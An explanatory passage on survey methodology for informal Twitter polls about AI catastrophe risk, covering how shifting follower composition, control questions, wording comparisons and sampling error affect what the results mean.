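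A trend on AI would be harder to interpret because her following may be changing. Suppose that 70% of her rationalist-adjacent voters expect a catastrophe, 30% of the others do, and nobody ever changes their mind. If the rationalist-adjacent share of voters rises from 30% to 60%, the share expecting a catastrophe rises 12 points, from 42% to 54%, which would look like growing fear. Aella's campaigning on AI risk could easily attract more rationalist-adjacent followers, and closing her account in 2025 immediately changed who could vote.

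Aella could test whether her voters had changed by asking the same control question with each AI poll, such as whether people had heard of LessWrong before 2020. A person's answer to that shouldn't change, so a shift in the results would mean that different people were voting. Steady results would make a real change of opinion more likely, though voters could still differ in ways the control question didn't detect.

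Comparing two wordings is probably the best use of her polls. The blogger who defended Twitter polls once asked his followers whether they themselves were struggling, and their answers were more cheerful than those another account had received when it asked how stable other people seemed. When he then asked his own followers the other account's question word for word, he got mostly the same answers as that account had, so most of the gap came from the wording rather than from a difference in audience.

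Aella could ask in one poll whether AI will kill everyone, and in another whether it will kill everyone or permanently take control. With 2,500 votes in each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 3 percentage points. Selection would bias both results in roughly the same direction, so much of the bias would cancel out when she compared them. The gap might be a different size among the public, because many of her followers already know the difference between extinction and loss of control, and people new to the subject might treat the two questions as the same.

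The two polls would also have to reach similar people. The blogger recorded his result early because a new repost might bring in different voters. One of his readers pointed out that followers who had seen the argument could have voted to reproduce the other account's result, and wished Twitter could show two versions of a poll to random halves of an audience. Without that feature, Aella could run the pair twice, some weeks apart, and reverse the order the second time.
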